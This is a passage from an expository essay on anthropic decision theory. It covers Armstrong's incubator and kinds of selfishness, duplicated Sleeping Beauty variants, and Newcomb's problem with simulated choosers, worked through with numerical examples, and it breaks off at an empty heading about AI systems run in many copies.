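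DiGiovanni uses Conitzer's case to argue that refusing to update doesn't guarantee good plans. As DiGiovanni understands the proofs, EDT without this kind of updating matches the best plan if agents act identically when, and only when, they have the same information, and if each agent cares about the others' payoffs as much as its own. Conitzer's case fails the first condition because the agent acts identically with different information.

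DiGiovanni also describes the reverse case, in which people have the same information but might act differently. Ten people close their eyes. On heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and on tails, all ten do. Each person in a red jacket can accept a deal that wins, say, 5 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Someone who still gives heads a credence of 1/2 after seeing their red jacket, and who doesn't treat accepting as evidence about what the others do, values the deal at ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = 2. But the average result of accepting is ½ × 1/10 × 5 − ½ × 1 = −0.25 per person, because on heads only one person in ten gets the chance to win. This person ignores the nine extra red jackets on tails, both as evidence about the coin and as a reason to multiply the stakes.

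The updateless method refuses this deal and Conitzer's repeated bet whether or not the choices are linked, because the payoffs from separate bets simply add up. In the charity vote the payoffs interact, so if Ann's policy settles only her own vote, her best policy depends on what the others will do, and scoring her policies by the prior gives the same two stable answers as CDT. The method favors "no" over "yes" only if she can treat the deciders' votes as the result of one policy, because they reason alike or agreed on it beforehand.

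## Duplicated people: how the best choice depends on what copies want

Beauty's wakings share one bank account, and the voters all care about the same charity, but duplicated people may not want the same thing. In Nick Bostrom's incubator case, a machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two identical people in separate, identical rooms. It then offers each person Beauty's coupon, which costs *x* and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. Nobody can tell whether someone is in the other room.

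The numbers are the same as in Sleeping Beauty, but each person has their own money. Nobody can make a plan beforehand, because the people who face the choice don't exist until after the toss.

Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) looks for the right price without first deciding what these people should believe about the coin. The argument uses only facts that thirders and halfers both accept: the coin's prior probability, what the copies want, and the fact that they are identical and so choose alike.

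Even identical people can want different things. Armstrong's example is two nationalists who share the motto "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Similarly, two copies may both think "I want the chocolate" but disagree about who should have it.

### Three principles in place of a plan

Armstrong's first principle is consistency over time. An agent can commit herself to a later decision, unless her later self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. She might put money in escrow, for example, or just try to be consistent. This is enough for Beauty if she wants the same thing at every waking, because she can choose a price on Sunday and keep to it. It doesn't let her Monday self bind her Tuesday self, who remembers nothing of Monday.

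In the incubator problem, nobody exists beforehand who could commit to a choice, as Sleeping Beauty can on Sunday, so Armstrong adds the principle that outside details are irrelevant. If two problems have the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should choose the same way in both, however the problems arose. We can therefore imagine an earlier person whom the machine copies, work out what she would commit her copies to, and apply the answer to people who were not copied from anyone.

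In support, Armstrong imagines that Beauty takes another drug, which erases her memories from before Monday but not her preferences or general knowledge. Someone then offers, for a fee, to restore those memories while she decides about the coupon. It seems that she shouldn't pay, since the memories wouldn't help her decide. DiGiovanni thinks that an agent without a commitment has no reason to choose as if it were still planning, and so would presumably object to basing a real choice on an imaginary ancestor.

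Neither principle is enough if the copies are selfish, because an ancestor cannot commit them to a common goal that they don't have. For this case, Armstrong uses the principle that inside details are irrelevant. Under this principle, agents should choose the same way in two situations if the setup and the possible joint decisions are the same, and each joint decision has the same value for each agent in both. One copy buying while the other refuses is not a possible joint decision, because identical copies with identical information must make the same choice.

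### Adding or averaging

Suppose first that the copies care only about a single cause, such as raising a company's share price. All their winnings go to that cause, so an imagined ancestor would make the same calculation as Beauty on Sunday. Buying is worth 1 − 3*x*/2, so the ancestor would want the copies to pay up to 2/3.

The limit is the same for copies who want the greatest total welfare, because a gain for two people counts twice. They needn't be altruistic towards everyone. A copy may put herself ahead of Cinderella, as long as she doesn't mind whether she or her duplicate gets the chocolate. (A complete altruist would also care about the bookmaker's losses, so Armstrong has an unconscious machine offer the bet.)

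Now suppose the copies care about their average welfare. Each of them gains 1 − *x* on tails, so the average gain is also 1 − *x*, and the expected value is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*. They should pay no more than 1/2. At a price of 0.60, copies who add up their welfare expect a gain of 0.10 and buy, while copies who average it expect a loss of 0.10 and refuse, even though both assign tails a probability of 1/2.

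*Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (Armstrong, 2011) gives an example of how averaging can make sense as a goal for one person who wakes twice. Beauty takes her winnings in chocolate, eats it immediately, and values only the pleasure she can remember a week later. Because of the drug, she will remember only one of her two wakings on tails, so the second chocolate adds nothing.

The averaging price changes if the copies also care about other people. Suppose there are Ω outsiders, who take no part in the bet. On tails, the population is 2 + Ω, and buying raises average welfare by 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + Ω). On heads, the population is 1 + Ω, and buying lowers the average by *x*/(1 + Ω). The expected gain and loss are equal when

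*x* = 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω).

This is 1/2 with no outsiders, 0.57 with one, 0.60 with two and 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of outsiders grows. With no outsiders, a second copy doubles the population, which cancels the benefit of a second winning coupon. In a large population, one more person hardly affects the average, so the second coupon adds almost its full value.

It is odd that people who neither buy coupons nor gain from them affect the price, and one version of halving has a similar problem. On this view, a person should reason as if she had been picked at random from a "reference class" of observers in the actual world. If the class includes the Ω outsiders, a person who finds herself in one of the rooms should give tails a credence of 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), which equals the averaging price. Armstrong therefore compares the dispute over whom to include in the reference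 class to a choice about whom to care about.

Averaging can also look like pessimism. Suppose event X would save humanity, so that 10 trillion people live in total instead of 100 billion. Event Y is independent of X, and each has probability 1/2. An averaging agent can choose a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens. She values the Y coupon about fifty times as highly, because the X coupon pays only when there are many people to average over. She gives X and Y equal probability, even though her choice of Y might suggest that she expects humanity to die out.

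### Two ways to be selfish

To define selfishness, it helps to name the two possible people Beauty and Snow White. On heads, the machine creates only one of them, with equal probability for each. Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. If Beauty is *physically selfish*, she cares only about Beauty and is indifferent to a world where only Snow White exists. If she is *psychologically selfish*, she doesn't care about a duplicate who exists alongside her, but she values the only person in the heads world, whether that is Beauty or Snow White, because the two are psychologically identical.

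The table gives the value to Beauty of a policy of buying at price *x*.

| Outcome | Probability | Total welfare | Average welfare | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
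| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Psychological selfishness has the same entries as average welfare, so by the principle about inside details it also has the same highest price, 1/2. A physically selfish Beauty expects −¼*x* + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*, half of what she would expect if she cared about total welfare. Halving every value doesn't change a decision, so Armstrong gives her a highest price of 2/3. The principle applies less directly here, because her values in the two heads rows are half of the total only on average, not in each row.

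In 2011, Armstrong gave all selfish copies a limit of 1/2 because their case resembles averaging. Beluga, a LessWrong user, replied in the post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* that the limit should be 2/3. Beluga imagines a gnome in each room before the toss. A person is certain to appear in the gnome's room on tails but has only an even chance of appearing there on heads, so when someone appears, the gnome should raise its credence in tails to 2/3. If it then adopts that person's selfish goal, it will advise paying up to 2/3. This is ordinary updating, because the gnome exists however the coin lands, and Beluga sees no reason for a selfish person to ignore the advice.

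People who care about total welfare should ignore a gnome that reasons this way. It would tell them to pay up to 4/5, the same price that a thirder using EDT sets in Sleeping Beauty. As with Ann's vote, the calculation leaves out a case that the policy affects. In that case the gnome's own room is empty, and the same advice costs the person in the other room money. Leaving this case out is right for a physically selfish person, because she doesn't exist in it and has no stake in the other person's money.

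In a comment on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai raised a further problem. Suppose the machine always uses Room 1 on heads. It tells a selfish copy that she is in Room 1 and offers her a ticket that pays 1 on heads. Armstrong answered that before she knew her room, she would have committed to paying up to 2/3 for such a ticket, because on tails she had only an even chance of being in Room 1 and having to pay. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she is sure to pay on tails, so she wants to pay no more than 1/2.

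At a price of 0.60, she would therefore value the commitment at ½ × 0.40 − ¼ × 0.60 = 0.05. Once she learns she is in Room 1, she values the ticket at −0.10 and would pay to cancel it, which a bookmaker could exploit. Armstrong's explanation is that learning her room changes what a selfish copy wants as well as what she knows.

Wei Dai also imagined 100 strangers, 99 of whom hear how a coin landed, while one hears the opposite. A selfish person who hears "heads" should surely pay up to 0.99 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. But if she averages only over the people who heard "heads", she will pay only up to 0.50, because the one person misinformed if it landed tails gets as much weight as the 99 correctly informed if it landed heads. Armstrong replied that the average should cover all 100 people, which gives 0.99. Wei Dai answered that this was inconsistent with how the method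 had treated the copy in Room 1, where it averaged only over people who might be her.

Physical selfishness avoids the problem with the strangers. Each stranger cares about one particular person, who is 99 times as likely to hear "heads" if that is true as if it is false. Physical selfishness therefore seems closer to what we ordinarily mean by selfishness, while psychological selfishness makes sense only for exact duplicates. Armstrong doesn't choose between the two. He concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who could change their definition of it would have a reason to.

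### Linked decisions

To extend the method from identical copies to agents who differ, Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. Two examples are "we will both do the same thing" and "we will do opposite things". A linking is *self-confirming* if the agents make it true by believing it.

If two players in a prisoner's dilemma believe that they will act alike, each compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Both then cooperate, so their belief is self-confirming. If they believe that they will act in opposite ways, each expects to do best by defecting while the other cooperates. Both then defect, so their belief is false.

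Under *anthropic decision theory*, an agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same. It then maximises its expected payoff given that linking, using the prior probabilities, as updateless decision theory does.

Suppose that the copies serve one cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon enough to value it at 5 pence more than its face value. Neither gives any weight to whether the other likes it. At a price of 60 pence, a copy who ignores the link between their choices expects a loss of 10 pence, or 5 if she likes the coupon, so she refuses. If both assume that they will act alike, each expects the cause to gain 10 pence, so both buy, and their assumption holds.

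At 68 pence this no longer works. If the copies assume they act alike, buying loses the cause 2 pence on average. A copy who doesn't like the coupon refuses, but one who does would buy it for the extra 5 pence, so the assumption could be false. If they drop the assumption, both refuse, so they act alike only because they don't rely on doing so. Armstrong's linking therefore covers prices below two-thirds of a pound and prices more than 5 pence above that, but not those in between.

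The theory is incomplete for agents who differ, because there may be several self-confirming linkings and the agents may prefer different ones. They then have to negotiate which one to use, and Armstrong assumes that they have already agreed how to divide the gains. CDT can also be seen as relying on a self-confirming linking, in which each agent expects the other to choose as if their decisions were independent.

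A causal decision theorist could object that Armstrong assumes what is in dispute. If a copy considers only the outcomes in which both buy or both refuse, she is treating her own choice as evidence about the other's, as an evidential decision theorist would. Armstrong acknowledges the objection and replies that even causal agents would want others, including their own future copies, to follow the principle about inside details. Since only selfish copies need the principle, we can think of it as a deal that would benefit all of them.

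Armstrong illustrates the reply with an imaginary brand that compels its bearer to cooperate with every other bearer. A CDT agent who already faces the choice has no reason to take the brand. But if she and the other agents had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want them all to have it. Real agents can get the same result by committing themselves in advance.

The reply explains why someone would want to create linked copies, but not why a copy who has made no commitment should act as if she were linked. How much this matters depends on what the copies want. If they serve a cause, a halfer who uses CDT turns down the profitable purchase at 0.60, as in Sleeping Beauty. If they are selfish, neither gains nor loses from what the other buys, and a CDT copy pays up to her credence in tails, which is 2/3 for a thirder and 1/2 for a halfer. Armstrong's two kinds of selfishness give the same two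 limits, so his distinction may have moved the disagreement between thirders and halfers without resolving it.

The same disagreement appears in Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists don't know whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who reasons like a thirder is almost certain that the larger number is right, and will bet on it at extreme odds even when strong experimental evidence points the other way. Armstrong supposes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger a trillion trillion. If they care about total welfare, odds of a trillion trillion to one are reasonable, because they all win together in the larger universe. Armstrong says that selfish philosophers would bet at even odds, but this is true only of psychologically selfish ones. Physically selfish philosophers would also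 accept the extreme odds, as Beluga recognises, so the paradox remains for them.

### Whether duplication is a different game

Armstrong treats memory loss and duplication as variants of one problem. Janda (2023), in *Doppelgänger Changes the Game*, argues that they are different kinds of game, so thirders needn't give the same answer in both. In Janda's case, Beauty wakes on Monday and then leaves. If the coin lands tails, a perfect duplicate of her wakes on Tuesday. Neither can tell on waking whether she is the original.

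Critics of thirding use this case to support the worry about duplicates raised by Schwarz and by Kierland and Monton. If every possible waking gets equal credence, the credence in heads is 1/4 with two duplicates and 1/100 with 98.

Beauty is absentminded in the original problem, but with duplication nobody wakes twice. The standard definition also requires an information set to belong to a single player. Janda therefore draws two trees, inspired partly by Gilboa's treatment of the driver. In one, player 1 is the original and player 2 is the duplicate, and in the other they swap roles. When player 1 wakes, she can't tell which tree she is in. She has imperfect recall but isn't absentminded, because no course of events includes two of her decision points.

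Thirding and double halving therefore agree in this game. If all the courses have equal weight, both give heads 1/3. But Janda leaves open how much credence player 1 should give to being a duplicate. Player 1 can give 1/3 to being the original on heads, 1/3 to being the original on tails, and divide the last 1/3 among all the possible duplicates. Her credence in heads then stays at 1/3 however many duplicates there are.

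This stops player 1's confidence from approaching certainty, but it has an awkward result. With 98 duplicates, she would think that, if the coin landed tails, she is 98 times as likely to be the original as to be any particular duplicate. Yet nothing she can observe distinguishes these cases.

Changing the game also doesn't affect the price in the simplest cases. If the two players pool their winnings, the best limit is 2/3, as it is for one person who wakes twice. If they are selfish, we can add a fair coin toss to decide which of them is the original. On heads, Player 1 then loses *x* if she is the original and gets nothing if she never exists. On tails, she gains 1 − *x* in either role. These are the payoffs of a physically selfish Beauty, so the limit is again 2/3.

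The number of players does matter to betting arguments that depend on a guaranteed loss. In Hitchcock's Dutch book, a halfer who uses CDT loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the coin lands tails and a duplicate makes the second of the later bets, the original wins 15 and loses 10, ending 5 ahead, while the duplicate loses 10. Together they still lose 5, but neither of them is certain to lose. As Armstrong points out, such arguments rely on an assumption about how much the copies value each other.

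### Bets as a measure of concern

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that when copies bet on which of them they are, their best bets follow from their goals and needn't reflect any rationally required credence. The argument concerns *pure* self-locating uncertainty, in which someone may know everything about the world except which person in it she is. Waking up unsure of the time is usually different, because each possible time belongs to a different way the world might be.

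Adlam adapts an example from David Albert. A machine makes five copies of a sleeping person, destroys the original body, and assigns the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random. The copies spend a year in a coma, and each receives food in proportion to her number. When they wake, but before they can notice their size, each bets on her own number. They all reason alike, so they make the same bet.

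If the copies want the greatest number of winning bets, they should bet on 1, because two of the five will be right. If they instead care about each copy in proportion to her mass, they should bet on 10, provided that the copy with that number has more mass than the two with number 1 combined. In general, if the copies give the winnings of copy *i* a weight *c*ᵢ, their best strategy is the one they would choose if their credence in being copy *i* were *c*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights.

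Once the copies have decided whose winnings matter, the odds follow without further investigation. In an ordinary bet, by contrast, someone who wants to win as much as possible by betting on a loaded die still has to examine the die or watch it roll. Adlam concludes that for practical purposes the copies' credences are a "caring measure", a term from Hilary Greaves's work on quantum mechanics, and that rationality doesn't require people to care about their copies in any particular way.

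Adlam's more realistic example concerns Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random motions of matter and usually last only a moment. Some physical theories imply that many of them have exactly the experiences an ordinary person is having now. If everyone's winnings counted equally, a person with those experiences should bet on being a Boltzmann brain. But a Boltzmann brain won't last long enough to spend its winnings, so it would be reasonable to ignore those winnings and bet on being an ordinary person.

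This example also limits the argument, because it shows that people's bets need not reflect their credences. Someone may bet on being an ordinary person only because the bet is worthless to her if she isn't one, and still wonder whether she is. Similarly, a copy who bets on 10 because she cares about the heaviest copy may think her chance of being that copy is only 1/5. So the bets alone don't rule out a principle of reasoning that requires equal credences. Adlam argues separately that there is no such principle.

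Adlam sets Sleeping Beauty aside because it mixes ordinary uncertainty about the world with purely self-locating uncertainty. The incubator mixes them too, since how the coin landed is an ordinary fact and only the question of which room one is in on tails is purely self-locating. Adlam suggests in a footnote that the view supports double halving in Sleeping Beauty. Copies in the incubator who accepted this would keep their credence in tails at 1/2, but they could still pay up to 2/3 for the coupon if they cared equally about both people's winnings and believed their choices were linked.

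## Newcomb's predictor and the forgetful twin: when the other copy is a prediction

The copies in the incubator are separate people, each with their own money. In Newcomb's problem, the only other copy of the chooser may be inside a prediction.

A person stands in front of a clear box and an opaque box and can take either the opaque box alone or both. The clear box holds $1,000. A predictor that is nearly always right examined the person earlier. If it predicted that the person would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside, and otherwise it left the box empty. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

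EDT recommends taking one box ("one-boxing"), because doing so is evidence that the million is there. CDT recommends taking both ("two-boxing"), because the choice can't change what is in the opaque box and the clear box adds $1,000 either way. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that EDT favours one box when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, while CDT favours both at any accuracy. Someone choosing a policy before the examination would pick one-boxing, so CDT seems to depart from the best plan.

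But the predictor might work by simulating the person in front of the boxes. Treutlein (2017) points out in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that such a simulation would be useless if the chooser could tell whether they were in it. The real and simulated choosers are then indistinguishable copies, and neither can tell which one they are. Aaronson's 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* concluded that the chooser should take one box, and that this doesn't require influencing the past.

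Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, show how this changes the advice of CDT. Suppose the chooser has a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. If she is, one-boxing makes the predictor fill the opaque box, which is worth $1,000,000 to the real person. If she is the real person, one-boxing costs her $1,000. On average, one-boxing gains

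½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500.

A CDT agent who wants the real person to have the money therefore takes one box. Any credence above 1/1,001 in being the simulation would be enough.

### A predictor that is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues next consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. The predictor could achieve this accuracy by tossing a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. It is right half the time on heads and always right on tails.

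This case has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, because the chooser decides once on heads and twice on tails. Thirding gives her a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation. Double halving assigns tails a credence of 1/2 and splits it equally between her being the simulation and her being the real person, so her credence in being the simulation is 1/4.

A CDT agent takes one box under either credence if the clear box holds $1,000, but the agent's choice depends on the credence if it holds $400,000.

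- In advance, one-boxing is worth 750,000 and two-boxing is worth 250,000 + 400,000 = 650,000, so the best policy is to take one box.
- For a thirder with CDT, one-boxing gains ⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 400,000 = 66,667, so she takes one box.
- For a halfer with CDT, one-boxing gains ¼ × 1,000,000 − ¾ × 400,000 = −50,000, so she takes both.

The chooser decides 1.5 times on average, and multiplying the thirder's gain by 1.5 gives 100,000, the advantage of one-boxing in advance. An EDT agent counts both copies' choices, so one-boxing gains it a million on tails and costs it the contents of the clear box on either result. The four combinations of belief and decision theory have the following limits.

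| Chooser | Credence in tails | Takes one box if the clear box holds less than |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer with CDT | 1/2 | $333,333 |
| Thirder with CDT | 2/3 | $500,000 |
| Halfer with EDT | 1/2 | $500,000 |
| Thirder with EDT | 2/3 | $666,667 |

The best policy has a limit of $500,000, so the two combinations that gave Beauty the right coupon price are also right here.

The halfer's mistake depends on how the predictor works. Suppose it always simulates the chooser, but a clerk reverses the result a quarter of the time. The predictor is still right 75% of the time, and every policy has the same value as before. But there are now always two copies, so thirding and double halving both give a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. A halfer with CDT then has a limit of $500,000 too. She therefore needs to know how the predictor makes its mistakes, although this makes no difference to the best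 plan. Cooper and colleagues prove that a thirder doesn't have this problem, because CDT with thirding supports the same policies in any two simulation models where the predictions depend on her policy in the same way.

### The forgetful twin

Another person's choice may resemble the chooser's in a more complicated way. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank. Each can cooperate with her sister by staying silent or defect by testifying against her. Theodora decides twice, and a drug makes her forget the first decision. She counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea cares only about her own payoffs, which are as follows.

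| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating costs Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, so ordinary CDT recommends defecting. But the twins think alike. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each waking with probability

*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

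This rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates, because Theodora is the more indecisive twin. Theodora cooperates both times with probability *F*(*p*)², which gains Dorothea 3, so Dorothea's expected payoff is

3*F*(*p*)² + 2(1 − *p*).

The best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. Always cooperating and always defecting are each worth 2.08.

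To apply thirding, Cooper and colleagues rebuild *F* from simulations. Suppose that at each waking Theodora simulates Dorothea three times, and each simulation cooperates independently with probability *p*. Theodora does what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. At least two of the three simulations cooperate with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so Theodora cooperates with probability

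5/6 × (3*p*² − 2*p*³) + 1/6 × (1 − 3*p*² + 2*p*³),

which multiplies out to *F*(*p*). The two wakings contain six simulations, and with Dorothea herself there are seven copies. Dorothea therefore has a credence of 1/7 in being herself and 6/7 in being a simulation. (Double halving gives the same answer, because there are always seven copies.)

If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two at that waking disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Cooperating then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that waking by 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3. This gains Dorothea 3, but only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, which has probability *F*(*p*). Altogether, cooperating in a simulation gains 4*p*(1 − *p*)*F*(*p*), and the gains and losses balance when

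6/7 × 4*p*(1 − *p*)*F*(*p*) = 1/7 × 2.

The solutions are about 0.88 and 0.36. A CDT agent who expects to follow the best policy, 0.88, therefore has no reason to change it. But she also has no reason to change if she expects to follow 0.36, the worst policy, which is worth about 1.68. The same is true if she expects to defect every time, because then no simulation can change a majority. As in the three-action game, CDT with thirding can confirm the best policy but doesn't always lead to it.

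This can also happen in Newcomb's problem, if the predictor follows the majority of three simulations. A chooser who is certain to take both boxes thinks a single simulation can't change the prediction, so she takes both and gets $1,000. But with the usual amounts, she would take one box if she thought each of the other copies had even a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking one.

Neal notes that a chooser may do best by randomising if the predictor relies on several somewhat unreliable simulations. Randomising can also be best with perfect simulations, if the predictor follows the majority of three that randomise independently. With $400,000 in the clear box, always taking one box yields $1,000,000, but taking one box with probability 0.93 yields about $1,014,000 on average, because the chooser sometimes gets the clear box as well and a single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the prediction.

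### How far simulations can stand in for other people

The majority vote works because *F* is a polynomial. If Theodora bases her choice on a fixed number of simulated choices, her probability of cooperating is a sum of terms such as *p*²(1 − *p*), so these simulations can reproduce only polynomials exactly. Cooper and colleagues show that, with two actions, simulations can reproduce a polynomial exactly if its value is strictly between 0 and 1 whenever *p* is, or if it is always 0 or always 1.

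The function 4*p*(1 − *p*) fails this test because it reaches 1 at *p* = 1/2. It is 0 at *p* = 0, so Theodora would have to defect whenever all her simulations defected. At *p* = 1/2, they would sometimes all defect by chance, so she couldn't be certain to cooperate.

Simulations can still approximate any continuous function (one without jumps). In a second version of the twins' story, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, so she cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. Theodora cooperates both times with the same probability, so her chance of cooperating at each waking is the square root of 0.8*p* + 0.1. Dorothea's expected payoff is 2.1 + 0.8*p*, so she should always cooperate.

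A square root isn't a polynomial, but Theodora can run *N* simulations at each waking and apply the square-root formula to the share that cooperate. As *N* grows, Dorothea becomes almost certain that she is a simulation, but each simulation has less effect on Theodora. The gain from cooperating in a simulation is about 2.4/(2*N* + 1), and the loss from cooperating as herself is 1.6/(2*N* + 1). A CDT agent therefore cooperates if *N* is large enough.

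For any continuous dependence, the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the original. But an approximation can contain small ripples, and a CDT agent may have no reason to leave the top or bottom of a ripple, so almost any policy can look stable if the approximations are badly chosen.

The simulations don't need to match the whole function if the agent already has a policy in mind. CDT considers changing one act at a time, so they only have to reproduce the effect of a small change from that policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when *F* is differentiable at that policy, meaning that it has a definite slope there.

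Their most general method, *generalised generalised thirding*, does without simulations. Suppose the agent moves a small share ε of its probability towards an action *a*. For each other decision maker whose choices depend on the agent's policy, the method uses a weight ρ and a policy τ(*a*), chosen so that the decision maker's own policy moves a share ερ of the way towards τ(*a*). The agent's credence in being at a decision point is then proportional to

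ρ × (expected number of visits to that point).

If the agent is at another decision maker's point, it treats choosing *a* as making that decision maker follow τ(*a*). An exact copy can have a weight of 1 and take *a* itself, which gives ordinary thirding.

In the story with the drug, Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea's own decision a weight of 0.8 and each of Theodora's a weight of 2. Dorothea's credence in being herself is then 0.8/(0.8 + 2 + 2) = 1/6. If she is Dorothea, she loses 2 by cooperating, and if she is Theodora, she gains 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Her average gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates.

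If every dependence is differentiable, the link between CDT and slopes that held in the three-action game also holds here. A CDT agent using this method has no reason to change its policy if and only if the expected payoff in advance doesn't slope upwards towards any action. The best policy always meets this condition, but so does Dorothea's 0.36 in the first version, where the slope is zero because the payoff is at its minimum.

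### Poisoned wine and matching choices

The method can fail when the predictor's behavior changes abruptly with the probabilities in the agent's policy. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it expects the agent to drink with any probability above zero. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. An agent that drinks with probability *p* has an expected payoff of −100*p*, so the best policy is never to drink.

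Suppose the agent expects to follow this policy. If it is the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink even if the wine is poisoned. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe and drinking gains 1. The agent therefore has a reason to drink if it has any credence in being the real agent.

The agent loses only if it drinks and the prediction also changes, and CDT evaluates the two changes separately. With a smooth dependence, a small change in policy hardly ever produces both. But here, even a tiny probability of drinking makes the predictor certain to poison the wine. Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief can support the best policy in this case if it requires the agent to give some credence to being an exact copy that may exist, to believe that its choice there influences what the copy does, and to give no credence to situations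 that its policy rules out.

The method can also fail when the copies don't randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or refuse. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if the simulation refused. When the real and simulated agents can toss separate coins, the best policy is to pick a box by a fair toss, for an average profit of 50 cents. CDT with thirding supports only this policy.

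However, if the real agent and the simulation always make the same choice, taking a box loses the real agent $1, so the best policy is to refuse. But an agent who expects to refuse thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box. If it is the real agent, it expects to gain 50 cents by taking one, and if it is the simulation, it has nothing to lose. So it takes a box instead of following the best policy, whatever its exact credence that it is the real agent.

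### Whether a chooser could be the prediction

Aaronson argues that reliable prediction requires a copy of the person. A person could base the choice on anything, such as whether some childhood memories contain an odd number of letters. A predictor that always predicts the choice correctly must therefore be able to predict everything else about the person, and Aaronson counts anything that can do this as another instance of them.

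A commenter on the post replied that the predictor only has to predict one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. If Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether the person knew and accepted it. This seems right about most people, who don't choose boxes by counting letters. Aaronson's argument also gives little reason to think that a predictor with 75% accuracy runs copies, because such a predictor can miss many unusual reasons for choosing and still be right that often.

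Neal agrees that almost perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, and that CDT then recommends one box. But a less accurate predictor could be built with present technology, using statistics such as how often philosophy graduate students take both boxes. A student who doesn't know this figure, but considers herself typical, can treat her own choice as evidence of it, so EDT may recommend one box. But if she knows the predictor counted only other people's choices, she has no reason to suspect she is a simulation. Neal concludes that she should take both boxes.

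Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps believe it might be the prediction even if nobody literally simulates it. Their possible justification is that whether something counts as the agent depends only on how it behaves or functions. This is hard to accept in the student's case. A tally of other students' choices may match her choice, but it has no thoughts about the boxes, so she can tell she isn't the tally.

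The same objection applies to Dorothea. The story describes a sister who thinks like her, and the simulations are only a way of reproducing the curve. Dorothea may also be able to tell the twins apart, for example by the colour of their shoes. Cooper and colleagues don't want such differences to limit which decision maker she might believe she is, partly because CDT would then depart from the best plan. That makes the belief desirable but isn't evidence that it is true.

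The method doesn't determine Dorothea's credences either. In the story with the drug, one choice of weights gives her a credence of 1/6 that she is herself, a simulation model that matches only small changes gives 1/3, and a model with very many simulations gives almost 0. She cooperates under all three, and nothing she observes favours one over another. The numbers therefore seem to be weights in a calculation rather than her opinion about who she is.

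The beliefs aren't completely arbitrary. Cooper and colleagues require them to reflect how the other choices vary with the agent's policy and don't let them depend on the payoffs, so nobody can adjust them to justify a favourite bet. Even so, the results are better as a proof that CDT can reproduce a plan than as advice about what to believe. Adopting a belief because of the choices it leads to is also open to DiGiovanni's objection, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, that beliefs about the world shouldn't depend on one's decision theory.

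A causal decision theorist may also deny that there is a conflict to resolve. Cooper and colleagues judge plans as EDT does, by what a policy is evidence for. If the predictor relied on the chooser's genes, a plan made after birth couldn't change the prediction, so a CDT agent would plan to take both boxes and later do so. But if the predictor is going to simulate her, her plan can affect what the simulation does, so she has a reason under CDT to plan to take only one box.

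Even with good evidence of a simulation, a chooser must care about the real person for the argument for one-boxing to work. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post defending one-boxing, accepts that the argument may fail if she doesn't, while Aaronson assumes that the goal is to maximise the real person's earnings. A reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated person would find in the box, and another suggested that the predictor could end the simulation as soon as it had its answer. In that case, a simulation that cares only about itself gets nothing from either choice. A selfish chooser who thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person would then expect to gain $500 more by taking both boxes than by taking one, because her choice affects her own payoff only if she is the real person.

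## One AI system run in many copies

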